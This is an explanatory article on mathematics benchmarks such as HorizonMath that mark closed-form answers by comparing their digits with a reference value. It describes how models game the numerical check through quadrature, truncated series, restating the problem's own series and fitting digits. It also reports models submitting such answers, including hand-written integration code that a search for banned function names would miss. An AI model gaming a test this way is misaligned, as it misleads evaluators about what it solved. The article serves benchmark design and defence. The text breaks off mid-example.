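# Preventing numerical shortcuts in mathematics benchmarks that check answers by their digits

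## How digit-checked benchmarks work and why they can be passed without solving the problem

A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which researchers test and compare AI systems. If the problems have known answers, a program can compare each submission with an answer key. If the task is to prove something, an expert has to read the proof, or the solver has to write it in a formal language such as Lean, which a computer can verify line by line. Some recent benchmarks of research mathematics ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can compute but do not yet know how to express exactly. A program then evaluates the submitted formula and compares its digits with a reference value, a high-precision number that the builders obtained beforehand. This comparison is called the numerical check.

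The numerical check is fast and needs no human judge, but a submission can produce the right digits without containing the formula the problem asks for.

### Why builders check a formula by its digits

The area under the fourth power of the Airy function, a standard function of mathematical physics, from zero to infinity is exactly ln 3 / (24π²). A computer can approximate it as 0.0046380 by quadrature, which adds up thin slices of the area. The logarithm isn't apparent from the digits, and reaching the formula takes insight or a good deal of calculus, but checking a proposed formula against the digits takes only a pocket calculator. A computer can approximate the integral of the fifth power just as easily, but the project page *HorizonMath* listed it in March 2026 as having no known formula.

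Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark HorizonMath around this imbalance, in which candidate solutions are hard to produce but easy to check. Their paper, *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, calls it the generator-verifier gap. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, the version they presented at a machine-learning workshop in July 2026, contrasts automatic verification with formal proof verification and manual review, which are both expensive to scale. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project also has a collection of open problems with automatic verifiers. The collection's pilot release contains 14 problems, and Epoch charges for access to the verifiers, partly because each problem takes so much labour to create.

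For an unsolved problem, digits have a further attraction: they are often the only thing available to compare with. A benchmark of solved problems can hold the right formula and test whether a submission is algebraically equivalent to it. Nobody has the formula for an unsolved one. What the builders do have is the definition, usually an integral or an infinite series, and from that they can compute the value to fifty or a hundred digits. The missing formula also protects the benchmark against memorisation, since a model cannot have met in its training data an answer that nobody has written down. (That protection lasts only until somebody publishes a solution.)

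### What HorizonMath contains

To build *HorizonMath*, Wang, Motwani and ten co-authors used AI agents with web search to compile a long list of candidate problems from the research literature, which human experts then cut down. *HorizonMath* had 101 problems in March 2026 and 113 by the July workshop. The problems fall into three kinds, which the program checks in different ways.

| Kind of task | What the model submits | What the program does | Problems in March 2026 |
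|---|---|---|---|
| Closed form | A formula for a number or a function | Compares its digits with the reference value | 59 |
| Bound improvement | An object that beats the best published result | Validates the object and scores it against that result | 33 |
| Existence | An object that nobody has yet constructed | Tests every property the object must have | 9 |

A closed form is a finite expression built from an agreed list of constants, operations and functions. Nearly three fifths of the 101 problems in the March collection asked for a closed form, and 54 asked for a single constant. Problems asking for a single constant are still the majority in the 113-problem version.

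The builders also sort the problems into four levels of solvability. Level 0 holds ten problems with known solutions, which serve for calibration. If no model can solve them, something may be wrong with the test. Level 1 holds problems that the builders think known techniques or near-term AI could solve. Level 2 problems need significant new insight. Level 3 problems may have no solution, and solving one would be a major breakthrough. In March the three unsolved levels had 23, 60 and 8 problems. The levels rest on the builders' own judgement, and Wang and colleagues offer them as a guide to difficulty rather than a precise score.

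The digit problem affects only the closed-form tasks. One of the bound-improvement tasks, by contrast, requires seven rows of six whole numbers. Each row must start at 0 and increase, no difference between two numbers in the same row may occur twice anywhere in the array, and the largest entry must be below 112. A program can check all of these conditions exactly, and any array that meets them is a solution, however the model found it, because the task has no other requirements. A closed-form task requires a value written in a certain way, but comparing digits checks only the value.

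### A constant in search of a formula

One closed-form problem, at Level 1, concerns a number with the label I₀. It comes from physics. A spinor is a two-component object with which physicists describe particles such as electrons, and Takahashi (2024), in *Basis of spinors expressed by differential forms and calculating its norm*, looked for a way to write spinors in terms of differential forms, the dx, dy and dz of calculus. Having defined a notion of length for such expressions, he calculated the length, or norm, of the spinor and arrived at

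$$I_0 = \int_0^1 \bigl[\,2E(z)-(1-z)K(z)\,\bigr]\,w(z)\,dz \approx 1.77425, \qquad\text{where}\quad w(z)=\frac{4\sqrt{2}\,\bigl(1+\sqrt{z}\bigr)}{\pi\,(1+z)^3}.$$

K and E are the complete elliptic integrals of the first and second kinds:

$$K(z)=\int_0^{\pi/2}\frac{d\theta}{\sqrt{1-z\sin^2\theta}},\qquad E(z)=\int_0^{\pi/2}\sqrt{1-z\sin^2\theta}\;d\theta.$$

They are special functions, which are named functions beyond elementary ones such as powers, logarithms and sines. They come up so often (E gives the perimeter of an ellipse) that mathematicians treat them as known quantities and tabulate their properties.

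Takahashi also gave I₀ as a double integral over the part of the unit square that lies outside the unit circle:

$$I_0=\frac{2}{\pi}\iint \frac{xy\;dx\,dy}{\sqrt{(1-x)(1-y)(x^2+y^2-1)}}.$$

Converting one integral into the other still leaves an integral to evaluate, so it does not answer the question. Takahashi gave the value as about 1.774 and noted that its closed form was unknown.

Other results in his paper show the kind of formula a solver should look for. For a related family of expressions, the norm is 2ν + 1, where ν is the power involved. Another norm, about 0.896 under a different notion of length, equals B(1/2, 1/6)² / (6π²), where B is the beta function. This formula is finite, and its ingredients are defined independently of the norm. The HorizonMath task is to find such a formula for I₀.

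### From the prompt to the verdict

The prompt for I₀ states the integral, asks for a closed-form expression, lists some approaches that the builders do not accept, and ends with an answer template. Prompts for closed-form problems may also show a few digits of the reference value, because mathematicians also use numerical estimates to get a rough idea of a quantity before they try to determine it exactly. Of the two printed versions of the I₀ problem, the short statement gives 1.77425 and the full prompt gives no digits.

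The model replies with a Python function named `proposed_solution()`. The template imports mpmath, a Python library for arithmetic to as many digits as the user wants, and sets the precision to 100 digits. The model fills in only the line that defines the result. The task is to find a formula, but the answer is a short program that the builders must run to learn its value. Using mpmath makes numerical shortcuts harder to police because, besides special functions, the library has routines that numerically evaluate sums, integrals, limits and roots of equations. A model that uses it for the gamma function can also call its numerical integration routine.

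A second language model, the compliance checker, then reads the submitted code and decides whether it obeys the admissibility rules, the benchmark's list of what an answer may and may not contain. The rules forbid numerical integration, for example.

The numerical check runs the function and compares the result with the reference value. The two must agree to 20 decimal digits, or to as many digits as the builders have verified if that is fewer than 20. Most reference values come from scripts in the repository, and the rest come from published papers. Wang and colleagues ask contributors of new closed-form problems for either a script that computes the answer to at least 50 digits or a reliable academic source that gives the value.

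Wang and colleagues' pipeline diagram puts the compliance checker before the numerical check, but the rejected submissions they print had already passed a numerical screen when the checker rejected them. The order does not change which answers count, because a closed-form answer has to pass both. The repository also separates collecting answers from marking them, so the builders can re-mark an old set without querying the models again.

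### Four ways to match the digits

Without the compliance checker, a model could get credit for I₀ by any of four routes.

- It can compute the number, by having the function pass the defining integral to a quadrature routine, or by pasting in digits that it worked out earlier.
- A truncated series also works: the model expands the integral into an infinite sum, adds up enough terms to fix the first twenty digits, and presents the total as the exact value.
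- Restatement rewrites the problem's own definition in other notation, for example by calling a library function that stands for the very series or integral in the question.
- In digit fitting, the model takes a formula with some free numbers in it and adjusts those numbers until the value agrees with the digits it knows.

Models do submit such answers. In one configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 50 submissions that matched the digits and that the compliance checker then flagged.

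The numerical check cannot catch these answers because its only input is the number that the function returns. Two functions that return the same twenty digits get the same mark, whatever is inside them. The benchmark's builders typically obtain a reference value by integrating or by summing a series, with a script that does not use a closed form. That script would pass if pasted into `proposed_solution()`, since its output is the reference value. Choosing better closed-form problems cannot remove the difficulty, because a problem suits this kind of checking only if somebody can compute its digits without knowing the formula, and anyone who can do that can pass the check.

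Keeping the reference value secret would help less than keeping an ordinary answer key secret. The prompt defines I₀ completely, so a model that can run code can compute it to any number of digits. HorizonMath also publishes its reference values in the same data file as the problems.

Comparing more digits helps against some of these routes but not others. Quadrature of the defining integral and a truncated series both approximate I₀ itself, so if the builders asked for 200 digits instead of 20, the model could raise the precision or add more terms. A correct restatement equals I₀ exactly and would pass a comparison of any length. A formula fitted to the digits normally has a fixed value that is close but not equal to I₀, so a long enough comparison will expose it, unless the model had that many digits to fit in the first place.

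A real discovery can look much like a shortcut, since it too may be a formula with no proof, supported only by matching digits. Twenty matching digits do not prove that two numbers are equal, and Wang and colleagues treat a formula that passes both the numerical check and the compliance checker as a high-confidence conjecture until someone proves it. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed a short formula for I₀ in terms of the gamma function, and Bohle (2026) gave an elementary proof of it in *A Closed Form for a Spinor Norm Constant*, starting from Takahashi's double integral.

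The same weakness turns up wherever only the final answer counts. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a quadratic equation. One model derives the roots from the quadratic formula, a second makes a mistake and gets them wrong, and a third tries numbers until some satisfy the equation. Marking by the final answer catches the second model's mistake but gives the third the same credit as the first. The paper calls the third model's success solution hacking, meaning reaching a correct answer by a shortcut that replaces the reasoning step the problem was meant to test.

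Their complaint differs slightly from the problem in HorizonMath. In the quadratic example, both successful models end with the same correct roots, and the only fault is in how the answer was reached. In HorizonMath, a model that finds a true closed form for I₀ by trying combinations of gamma values has still found something missing from the literature, and the benchmark's builders would want to count it. A quadrature call adds nothing to the literature, even if the model arrived at it through long and careful reasoning. The admissibility rules therefore deal mainly with the contents of the submitted function, which requires the builders to define which expressions count as an exact answer.

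## What counts as an exact answer

Mathematicians often ask for an answer "in closed form", but they have never agreed on what the term covers. Borwein and Crandall (2010), in *Closed Forms*, call it "virtually devoid of rigor". They write that almost everyone would accept π + ln 2, but some would reject Euler's constant γ ≈ 0.57722, the limit of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n − ln n as n grows. They also expect opinion to vary between fields and over time, so a closed form that was acceptable in 2010 might have been unacceptable a century earlier. Benchmark builders need to settle on a definition because they have to accept or reject each submission.

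### Definitions on offer

Borwein and Crandall collect six attempts at a definition, most of them informal. In the online encyclopedia MathWorld, Eric Weisstein requires functions and operations from a generally accepted set, but he calls the choice of set rather arbitrary, since anyone could define a new function to be the infinite sum in question. A 1997 reply on the question site Dr. Math allows a finite number of symbols, which may stand for arithmetic, roots, exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions, factorials and a few others. Its writer treats the zeta, Bessel and hypergeometric functions as controversial. A dictionary entry that Borwein or Crandall helped to write requires "known and well understood quantities", and PlanetMath, another online encyclopedia, allows finite combinations of elementary functions.

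The other two attempts are precise enough for mathematicians to prove things about them. Chow, in *What is a closed-form number?*, started from two equations that had frustrated him at school:

$$x+e^x=0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2x^5-10x+5=0.$$

Anyone can compute the solutions to as many digits as they like, but Chow could find no exact expression for them. He could not simply define a closed-form number as a value of an elementary function. Constant functions are elementary, so every number would qualify. (PlanetMath's definition has the same flaw if one uses it for numbers.)

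His solution was the set of EL (exponential-logarithmic) numbers. It is the smallest set of complex numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply, divide, and take exponentials and logarithms without leaving the set. It contains 0, so it also contains e = exp(exp(0)), i = exp(½ log(−1)) and π = −i log(−1). Trigonometric functions can be written using exponentials of imaginary numbers, so the set covers everything on a school calculator. *Inexpressibility in Exp-Minus-Log* (Carney, 2026) shows that the number 1 and the operation exp(a) − log(b) generate the whole set.

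The definition is exact, but it is very hard to show that a particular number falls outside it. Chow and Daniel Richardson proved that the solutions of both equations do if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture is that if none of n complex numbers is a sum of rational multiples of the others, then those numbers and their exponentials include at least n numbers that satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients among themselves. A proof would settle many questions of this sort, but the conjecture remains unproved, and *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (2026) still assumes it.

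Carney gives an unconditional example of a number that is not EL, Chaitin's constant, which is the probability that a randomly chosen computer program eventually stops. It is not EL because every EL number can be computed to arbitrary precision and this one cannot. This argument doesn't apply to numeric-target problems, because their targets are always computable. The builders therefore cannot normally know whether a closed form exists.

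Borwein and Crandall's own proposal is much more generous. It rests on hypergeometric functions, which are infinite series whose successive terms have a simple ratio. The first term is t₀ = 1, and

$${}_pF_q(a_1,\dots,a_p;\,b_1,\dots,b_q;\,z)=\sum_{k\ge 0}t_k,\qquad \frac{t_{k+1}}{t_k}=\frac{(k+a_1)\cdots(k+a_p)}{(k+b_1)\cdots(k+b_q)}\cdot\frac{z}{k+1}.$$

Borwein and Crandall take all convergent series of this general type at algebraic values of z with |z| ≤ 1 (an algebraic number is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients). The numbers one can build from these by adding and multiplying form what they call the ring of hyperclosure. They believe any good definition must include this ring, though they do not offer it as the final definition.

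### Three numbers put to the test

Three numbers show how far apart these definitions are. The first is r ≈ 0.50668, one of the roots of Chow's quintic. Another is Γ(1/4) ≈ 3.62561, a value of the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The last is a hypergeometric value,

$$F={}_6F_5\bigl(1,1,1,1,1,1;\ \tfrac32,2,2,2,2;\ \tfrac14\bigr)\approx 1.01086.$$

| Definition | r | Γ(1/4) | F |
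|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Math's list | No known expression | In, if factorials of fractions count | Controversial |
| Chow's EL numbers | Out, if Schanuel's conjecture is true | No known expression | No known expression |
| Ritt's numbers (1948), which add all algebraic numbers | In | No known expression | No known expression |
| Ring of hyperclosure | In | Its fourth power is in | In |

The entry for the fourth power is less odd than it looks. The beta function, B(r, s) = Γ(r)Γ(s)/Γ(r + s), is hyperclosed whenever r and s are rational, and in the product

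$$B(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)\,B(\tfrac24,\tfrac14)\,B(\tfrac34,\tfrac14)=\Gamma(\tfrac14)^4$$

everything else cancels. To get Γ(1/4) itself, Borwein and Crandall move to a larger ring that also allows powers.

The dispute over r is about what an exact answer should provide. Chow excludes most algebraic numbers because "closed form" suggests something explicit, and a phrase like "the middle root of this polynomial" is not explicit. Borwein and Crandall find it increasingly perverse to treat a root of 2x⁵ − 10x + 5 differently from a root of 2x⁴ − 10x + 5, which has a formula in radicals that few people would want to use. *Nonnegativity Problems for Matrix Semigroups* (2023) uses a still broader definition of "elementary number" that admits isolated solutions of systems of polynomial and exponential equations. The solution of x + eˣ = 0 qualifies under that definition because the equation specifies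 it. The definition may suit a logician, but a benchmark that adopted it would have to accept, for many of its questions, an answer that only restates the question.

### Letting a software library draw the line

Wang and colleagues chose what they describe as a fairly open-ended convention for HorizonMath, since there was no agreed one to adopt. A closed form is a finite symbolic expression that uses only:

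- rational and algebraic numbers;
- the constants π, e, γ and Catalan's constant G ≈ 0.91597;
- exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric and hyperbolic functions;
- any special function that mpmath defines.

(Their description of the marking pipeline has a shorter list without special functions, but the rubric, the written instructions for the compliance checker, explicitly allows the gamma, zeta, polylogarithm, elliptic and hypergeometric functions.)

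All three test numbers fit this vocabulary, although r takes some work. It is an algebraic number, but a submission may not compute it with a numerical root-finder. The solver has to write it some other way. Rewriting the equation as x = 1/2 + x⁵/5 and substituting the right-hand side into itself again and again produces a series, and that series is hypergeometric:

$$r=\tfrac12\;{}_4F_3\bigl(\tfrac15,\tfrac25,\tfrac35,\tfrac45;\ \tfrac12,\tfrac34,\tfrac54;\ \tfrac{625}{4096}\bigr).$$

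Chow knew that special functions can express the roots of any polynomial, and found such answers unsatisfying because the functions are not elementary.

The convention bans unevaluated integrals, infinite series, limits and implicit definitions, with an exception for special functions. Without the exception, few expressions would qualify, since ζ(3) is itself an infinite series and mathematicians usually define Γ(1/4) by an integral. In practice, an answer can use an infinite process if mpmath has a function for it.

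This makes some distinctions look accidental. The equation xeˣ = 1 has the solution 0.56714…, which is W(1), where the Lambert W function is the inverse of xeˣ. Borwein and Crandall say that W became a closed form after developers added it to computer algebra systems, and they think W(1) is a splendid one, even though it is not an EL number if Schanuel's conjecture is true. By contrast, the Ramanujan–Soldner constant μ ≈ 1.45137 is the positive solution of li(x) = 0, where li is the logarithmic integral. The mpmath library has li but not its inverse, and Wang and colleagues list finding a closed form for μ as a Level 2 problem, one that needs significant new insight. If a later release of mpmath included an inverse of li, a solver could write μ in one call without anyone having learned anything new about it.

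Another HorizonMath problem also depends on the choice of library. Wang and colleagues ask for a formula for the eigenvalues of the angular prolate spheroidal equation, a differential equation from the theory of waves. SciPy, another Python library, and the commercial program Mathematica both have functions that return these eigenvalues. A benchmark that allowed answers to use any function in either one would need an extra rule to keep the problem open.

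A library is still a more practical boundary than most of the alternatives. Anyone can look up whether a function is in it, whereas people can disagree about whether a function is "known and well understood." Every function in mpmath also comes with an algorithm for computing it to high precision, which the numerical check needs. Borwein and Crandall expect a special function to have a significant literature and prefer that the literature include excellent algorithms. The benchmark's builders could keep the boundary fixed by naming a specific version of the library.

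A shorter list would exclude some good answers from HorizonMath. If only EL numbers counted, ln 3 / (24π²) would still be accepted as the fourth Airy moment, but GPT-5.4 Pro's formula for I₀ would not, because it uses gamma values. The published answers to some of the calibration problems that Wang and colleagues chose would also be excluded. One of these problems is W₄, an integral from the study of four-dimensional lattices, whose known value combines gamma and hypergeometric functions. Another is the integral of the cube of the elliptic function K, whose known value uses gamma functions.

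If the list of permitted functions were longer, more problems would become a matter of looking things up. The Meijer G-function, which mpmath includes, already covers a huge range of integrals. Borwein and Crandall describe a 2002 contest problem whose answer involves this function, and both Maple and Mathematica can find that answer unaided. HorizonMath excludes classes of problem that symbolic integration can solve, but the size of those classes depends on how general the permitted functions are.

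Even proving that a longer list can express more numbers is hard. *Can the quadratrix truly square the circle?* (2024) compares three EL-type fields, one with algebraic starting numbers, one that starts from e, and one that starts from a solution of eˣ = −x. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, each field is strictly larger than the one before. Otherwise, all three might be the same. Benchmark builders don't need to settle this question, because they only have to decide which expressions to accept, not determine which numbers have such an expression.

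### Renaming a series

A list of permitted functions is not enough, however, because a solver can use permitted functions to hand the question back. One of HorizonMath's calibration problems concerns the sum

$$S_5=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^5\binom{2n}{n}}=\frac12+\frac1{192}+\frac1{4860}+\cdots\approx 0.505429,$$

where $\binom{2n}{n}$ is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. Mathematicians have expressed the corresponding sums with first to fourth powers of n in terms of π, polylogarithms and related functions, and the task is to do the same for the fifth.

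There is a quick way to write S₅ as a single function value. Call the nth term aₙ. Going from n to n + 1 multiplies the binomial coefficient by 2(2n + 1)/(n + 1), so

$$\frac{a_{n+1}}{a_n}=\frac{n^5}{(n+1)^5}\cdot\frac{n+1}{2(2n+1)}=\frac{n^5}{2(n+1)^4(2n+1)}.$$

Hypergeometric series count from zero, so put n = k + 1. Multiplying top and bottom by k + 1 then gives the standard form:

$$\frac{(k+1)^5}{4\,(k+2)^4\,(k+\frac32)}=\frac{(k+1)^6}{(k+\frac32)(k+2)^4}\cdot\frac{1/4}{k+1}.$$

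The parameters can now be read straight off. There are six 1s on top, 3/2 and four 2s underneath, and z = 1/4. Since the first term of S₅ is 1/2,

$$S_5=\tfrac12\;{}_6F_5\bigl(1,1,1,1,1,1;\ \tfrac32,2,2,2,2;\ \tfrac14\bigr)=\tfrac12F.$$

This is exactly true, it is finite, and one call to mpmath's `hyper` function evaluates it to any number of digits. Yet it contains no more information than the question did. The function F stands for the same series, term by term, and the same recipe works for every series whose term ratio is a rational function of n. Wang and colleagues ban it in the fourth rule of their rubric, which covers answers that restate the defining expression as a computation. The rule names this case: if a problem defines a sum whose term ratio is rational, then writing that sum with `hyper` is a restatement. (Cutting S₅ off after enough terms breaks a different rule.)

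Compare it with the kind of answer the problem is after:

$$S_5=2\pi\,\mathrm{Cl}_4\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{3}\right)-\tfrac{19}{3}\,\zeta(5)+\tfrac23\,\zeta(2)\,\zeta(3),\qquad \mathrm{Cl}_4(\theta)=\sum_{n\ge1}\frac{\sin n\theta}{n^4}.$$

The right-hand side is still made of infinite series, because ζ and the Clausen function Cl₄ both stand for such series. But the binomial coefficients are gone, and the remaining series appear in many other problems. The formula lets us relate S₅ to those problems, and it would be hard to guess from the definition of S₅.

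½F is a closed form by Borwein and Crandall's definition, since F belongs to the ring of hyperclosure by construction. But their definition is meant to identify which numbers have closed forms, and a number's class is not enough to determine whether an expression answers a particular benchmark question.

### The same number under a different question

The fourth rule therefore depends on how the problem defines its target. If the definition is an integral, a limit or a differential equation, a hypergeometric value can count as a closed form. Under the rubric, the checker should not reject such an answer merely because an equivalent series exists.

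Banning all hypergeometric answers would exclude real results, but allowing them all would let through ½F for S₅. The integral W₄ has a known expression in hypergeometric and gamma functions, which Laporta conjectured and Zhou proved in 2018. Another HorizonMath problem is to find the Mahler measure of x³ + y³ + 1 − 5xy, which is the average of the logarithm of the polynomial's absolute value as x and y each run round the unit circle. Rogers found a hypergeometric formula for it.

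But the wording can also make a difference where the mathematics hardly does. For each n,

$$\frac{1}{n\binom{2n}{n}}=\int_0^1 x^{n-1}(1-x)^n\,dx .$$

Dividing by n⁴ and summing over n gives

$$S_5=\int_0^1\frac{\mathrm{Li}_4\bigl(x(1-x)\bigr)}{x}\,dx,\qquad \mathrm{Li}_4(y)=\sum_{n\ge1}\frac{y^n}{n^4}.$$

Suppose a benchmark asked for a closed form of this integral without mentioning the sum. A solver could expand Li₄, integrate each term, and get ½F in a few lines. Read literally, the rule would allow this answer to count as a "genuine closed form", because the problem defined an integral and the answer is a fixed hypergeometric value. But the number and the formula are the same as for the sum, and the solver has added only a textbook expansion.

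The wording of a question should still matter, because an answer cannot be judged without knowing what was given. The solution of x + eˣ = 0, for example, is −W(1), which is little more than a name, since W is defined as the function that solves equations of this kind. If the same value came out of a difficult integral, it would be a discovery. The weakness of the rule is that it compares the answer only with the definition in the prompt. A fairer rule would compare it with every representation of the target that is already in the literature or follows from it by a routine expansion. The builders can get close to that by listing excluded forms in the prompt, since the rubric gives such problem-specific restrictions priority over its general permissions.

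HorizonMath already has two problems with the same value, 0.66575980…, that differ only in the form of answer they ask for. The value is C₅, a constant from the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism. One problem asks for a closed form and the other for a decomposition into multiple zeta values, which are nested sums that generalise ζ. A formula using another kind of function could therefore solve the first but not the second. A third problem asks for a Bessel-function integral that is exactly 15/4 times C₅. The answer 15C₅/4 would be correct, but it would only restate the problem in terms of C₅.

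### Euler's constant from functions that contain it

In the examples so far the answer repeats the problem's own definition. A subtler kind of answer uses a function that looks unrelated to the target but has the target built into its standard description. Euler's constant γ shows how this happens. It is on the list of permitted constants, and finding a closed form for it is also a HorizonMath problem at Level 3, so a solver could simply return mpmath's built-in constant. That answer is plainly worthless. The next one is less plainly so:

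$$\gamma={}_2F_2(1,1;\,2,2;\,-1)-\Gamma(0,1)\approx 0.79660-0.21938=0.57722 .$$

Γ(0, 1) is a value of the upper incomplete gamma function, the integral of e⁻ᵗ/t from 1 to infinity. The identity is exact, uses two functions available in mpmath with small whole numbers as arguments, and does not use the limit that defines γ. Under a rule that considers only which functions and numbers an answer uses, it would count as the solution to a famous open problem.

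The identity comes from the way Γ(0, z) behaves near zero. Its standard expansion is

$$\Gamma(0,z)=-\gamma-\ln z+\sum_{k\ge1}\frac{(-1)^{k+1}z^k}{k\cdot k!}.$$

At z = 1 the logarithm vanishes. The remaining sum is hypergeometric, and the term ratio identifies it as the ₂F₂ above. So the "formula" takes a function with γ in its expansion, subtracts everything that is not γ, and returns what is left. The same trick works with the Bessel function K₀, whose expansion, as Borwein and Crandall note in their discussion of γ, contains the constant too. At z = 2 it rearranges to

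$$\gamma=\frac{1}{I_0(2)}\left(\sum_{n\ge1}\frac{1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac1n}{(n!)^2}-K_0(2)\right),$$

where I₀ is a companion of K₀. This version still has an infinite series in it, so it breaks another rule as well.

The seventh rule of the rubric deals with such identities, and its example is γ obtained from the incomplete gamma function or the related mpmath function `hyperu`. Under the rule's independence test, the checker should reject a special-function value if the target appears in the function's local expansion, in a derivative with respect to one of its parameters, in its normalisation, or in a standard identity at the chosen arguments. For example, the derivative clause covers −Γ′(1), which equals γ.

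Γ(0, 1) is not circular in the strict logical sense. One can define it by its integral and compute it by quadrature without ever hearing of γ. A better reason to reject the identity is that it has nothing to do with the number 1. The expansion holds for every positive z, so

$$\gamma={}_2F_2(1,1;\,2,2;\,-z)\,z-\ln z-\Gamma(0,z)$$

is true at z = 2, at z = 17 and everywhere in between. A relation that holds at every argument describes the functions, and solving it for γ only moves the constant to the other side of the equation. GPT-5.4 Pro's formula for I₀, by contrast, depends on the gamma function at exactly 1/4 and 3/4.

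Borwein and Crandall have the same difficulty within their own framework. They would like to count all values of classical special functions at algebraic arguments as closed forms, but they know of no hypergeometric form for γ and suspect that it may lie outside their ring. These positions are in tension. The ₂F₂ value is certainly hyperclosed, and γ is the difference between it and Γ(0, 1), so if Γ(0, 1) is a closed form, γ is too.

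### Where the independence test is hard to apply

The clause about standard identities is the most troublesome part of the test, since every true formula becomes a standard identity once enough people know it. One calibration problem asks for the triple sum ζ(3,3,3), which adds up 1/(n₁n₂n₃)³ over all whole numbers n₁ > n₂ > n₃ ≥ 1. The answer is

$$\zeta(3,3,3)=\frac{\zeta(3)^3-3\,\zeta(3)\,\zeta(6)+2\,\zeta(9)}{6}.$$

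The identity is standard and follows directly from the defining sum. Cubing ζ(3) gives the sum over all ordered triples, the next two terms remove the triples with repeated numbers, and dividing by 6 leaves one copy of each remaining triple. It is still the kind of answer the problem is meant to elicit, because it replaces a triple sum with single sums that people study for their own sake. Wang and colleagues report that GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, answered this problem correctly, but a checker that applied the clause literally would have had grounds to reject the answer.

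Resultants are harder still. The resultant of two polynomials is a number that equals zero exactly when they have a root in common. HorizonMath asks for the resultant of T₃₀ and P₂₀, which belong to two classical families, the Chebyshev and the Legendre polynomials. The roots of T₃₀ have simple exact expressions, so the usual product formula gives

$$\mathrm{Res}(T_{30},P_{20})=2^{580}\prod_{k=1}^{30}P_{20}\!\left(\cos\frac{(2k-1)\pi}{60}\right)\approx 3.5025\times10^{146}.$$

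This expression is finite and exact, and contains only cosines and a polynomial with rational coefficients, so it clearly meets Chow's definition. The fourth rule explicitly bans it, because it computes a resultant by evaluating one polynomial at the roots of the other. It is clear enough why Wang and colleagues ban this method. The formula is a definition of the resultant, and using it takes no insight into these two families.

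But the same rubric permits exact finite products and determinants of exactly specified matrices, as long as they represent the actual answer and do not disguise a forbidden form. The resultant is also the determinant of a 50-by-50 matrix whose entries come directly from the coefficients of the two polynomials. It is unclear whether this counts as a permitted determinant or a disguised restatement. The resultant is a rational number, so a solver could also compute it exactly and write it as a fraction, but another rule bars enormous unexplained integers.

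The remaining option is a general formula for the resultant of Tₙ and Pₘ, evaluated at n = 30 and m = 20. Such formulas exist for pairs of Chebyshev polynomials. For a Chebyshev and a Legendre polynomial, no general closed form is known, according to the source note that Wang and colleagues attach to the problem. They still place the problem at Level 0, among those with known solutions.

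## Numerical computation and truncated series inside an exact-looking answer

A HorizonMath answer is a Python function, so a model can submit one that computes the number when the builders run it, without solving the problem. Four of the eight rules in the compliance checker's rubric address this. Rule 1 bans numerical integration, and rule 3 bans numerical equation-solving. Rule 2 covers infinite series that the code cuts off after finitely many terms, and rule 5 covers library routines that estimate an infinite sum or product. The rules name the obvious functions, such as `quad`, `findroot` and `nsum`, but also cover routines that a model writes itself.

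They apply only to the submitted function. A model may do any amount of computation while looking for a formula, and the evaluation scripts that Wang and colleagues released can give OpenAI's models a tool for running code. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) also lets models run code, with mpmath and SciPy available and a limit of 30 seconds per call. Models submit their answers separately.

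### How quadrature reaches twenty digits

Gauss rules are quadrature methods that need the height of the curve at only a few points. An n-point Gauss rule takes a weighted average of n heights and is exact for every polynomial of degree up to 2n − 1 (Kabaila, 2026, *Custom-made Gauss quadrature*).

The number ln 3, which appears in the fourth Airy moment, is the area under 1/x from x = 1 to x = 3. The one-point rule multiplies the height in the middle, 1/2, by the width, 2, and gets 1. The two-point rule uses the heights at 2 ± 1/√3 and gets 12/11. More points improve the estimate quickly:

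| Points | Estimate of ln 3 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 1.090909 | 0.0077 |
| 3 | 1.098039 | 0.00057 |
| 4 | 1.098570 | 0.000042 |
| 9 | correct to 9 decimals | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 18 | correct to 20 decimals | 4 × 10⁻²¹ |

Polynomials approximate 1/x well on this range, and each extra degree reduces the error of the best fit by a factor of about 3.7. Each extra Gauss point integrates polynomials of up to two degrees higher exactly, so it reduces the error by a factor of about 14. A computer can evaluate 1/x eighteen times in well under a millisecond.

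Gauss rules gain digits more slowly if the curve behaves badly at an end of the range. The integrand of I₀ does, because it contains √z, whose slope is infinite at z = 0. Tanh-sinh quadrature copes with this as follows:

1. Rescale the range to run from −1 to 1, and replace x by tanh(½π sinh t). As x goes from one end to the other, t goes from minus infinity to infinity.
2. The substitution multiplies the integrand by a factor that dies away extremely fast. At t = 4 it is already about 10⁻³⁵, so the troublesome ends hardly count.
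3. Add up the values at evenly spaced points t, a distance h apart, and multiply the total by h.
4. Halve h and repeat until the result stops changing.

Each halving doubles the number of points. According to mpmath's *Numerical integration (quadrature)*, doubling the points roughly doubles the accuracy of both this method and Gauss-Legendre quadrature. Five halvings should therefore be enough to go from one correct digit to twenty.

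Much higher precision is also practical. According to its manual, PARI/GP, a computer algebra system for number theory, can compute well-behaved integrals to thousands of decimals in reasonable time. One example in the manual is the integral of 1/(eˣ − 1) − e⁻ˣ/x from zero to infinity, which equals Euler's constant γ. The computed value agrees with γ to 115 digits. Finding a closed form for γ is a Level 3 problem in HorizonMath, but computing γ this way takes two short lines of code.

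A model can do any of this without a library routine. One rejected submission, for a problem labelled `relativistic_fermi_pressure_integral`, contains its own integration code, which loops up to 14 times and keeps halving a step size h. Wang and colleagues identify it as tanh-sinh integration together with exp-sinh, a variant for infinite ranges. A simple search for the names of banned functions would have missed it.

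### Three points for a seven-dimensional cube

Another rejected submission integrates without a loop. The problem, `box_integral_b7_1`, asks for the average distance from a corner of a seven-dimensional unit cube to a random point inside it. Ordinary quadrature becomes expensive here, since eighteen points in each of seven directions make about 612 million combinations. PARI/GP already describes integration over more than two variables as lengthy. The submitted answer had only three terms:

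$$w_1\sqrt{x_1}+w_2\sqrt{x_2}+w_3\sqrt{x_3}.$$

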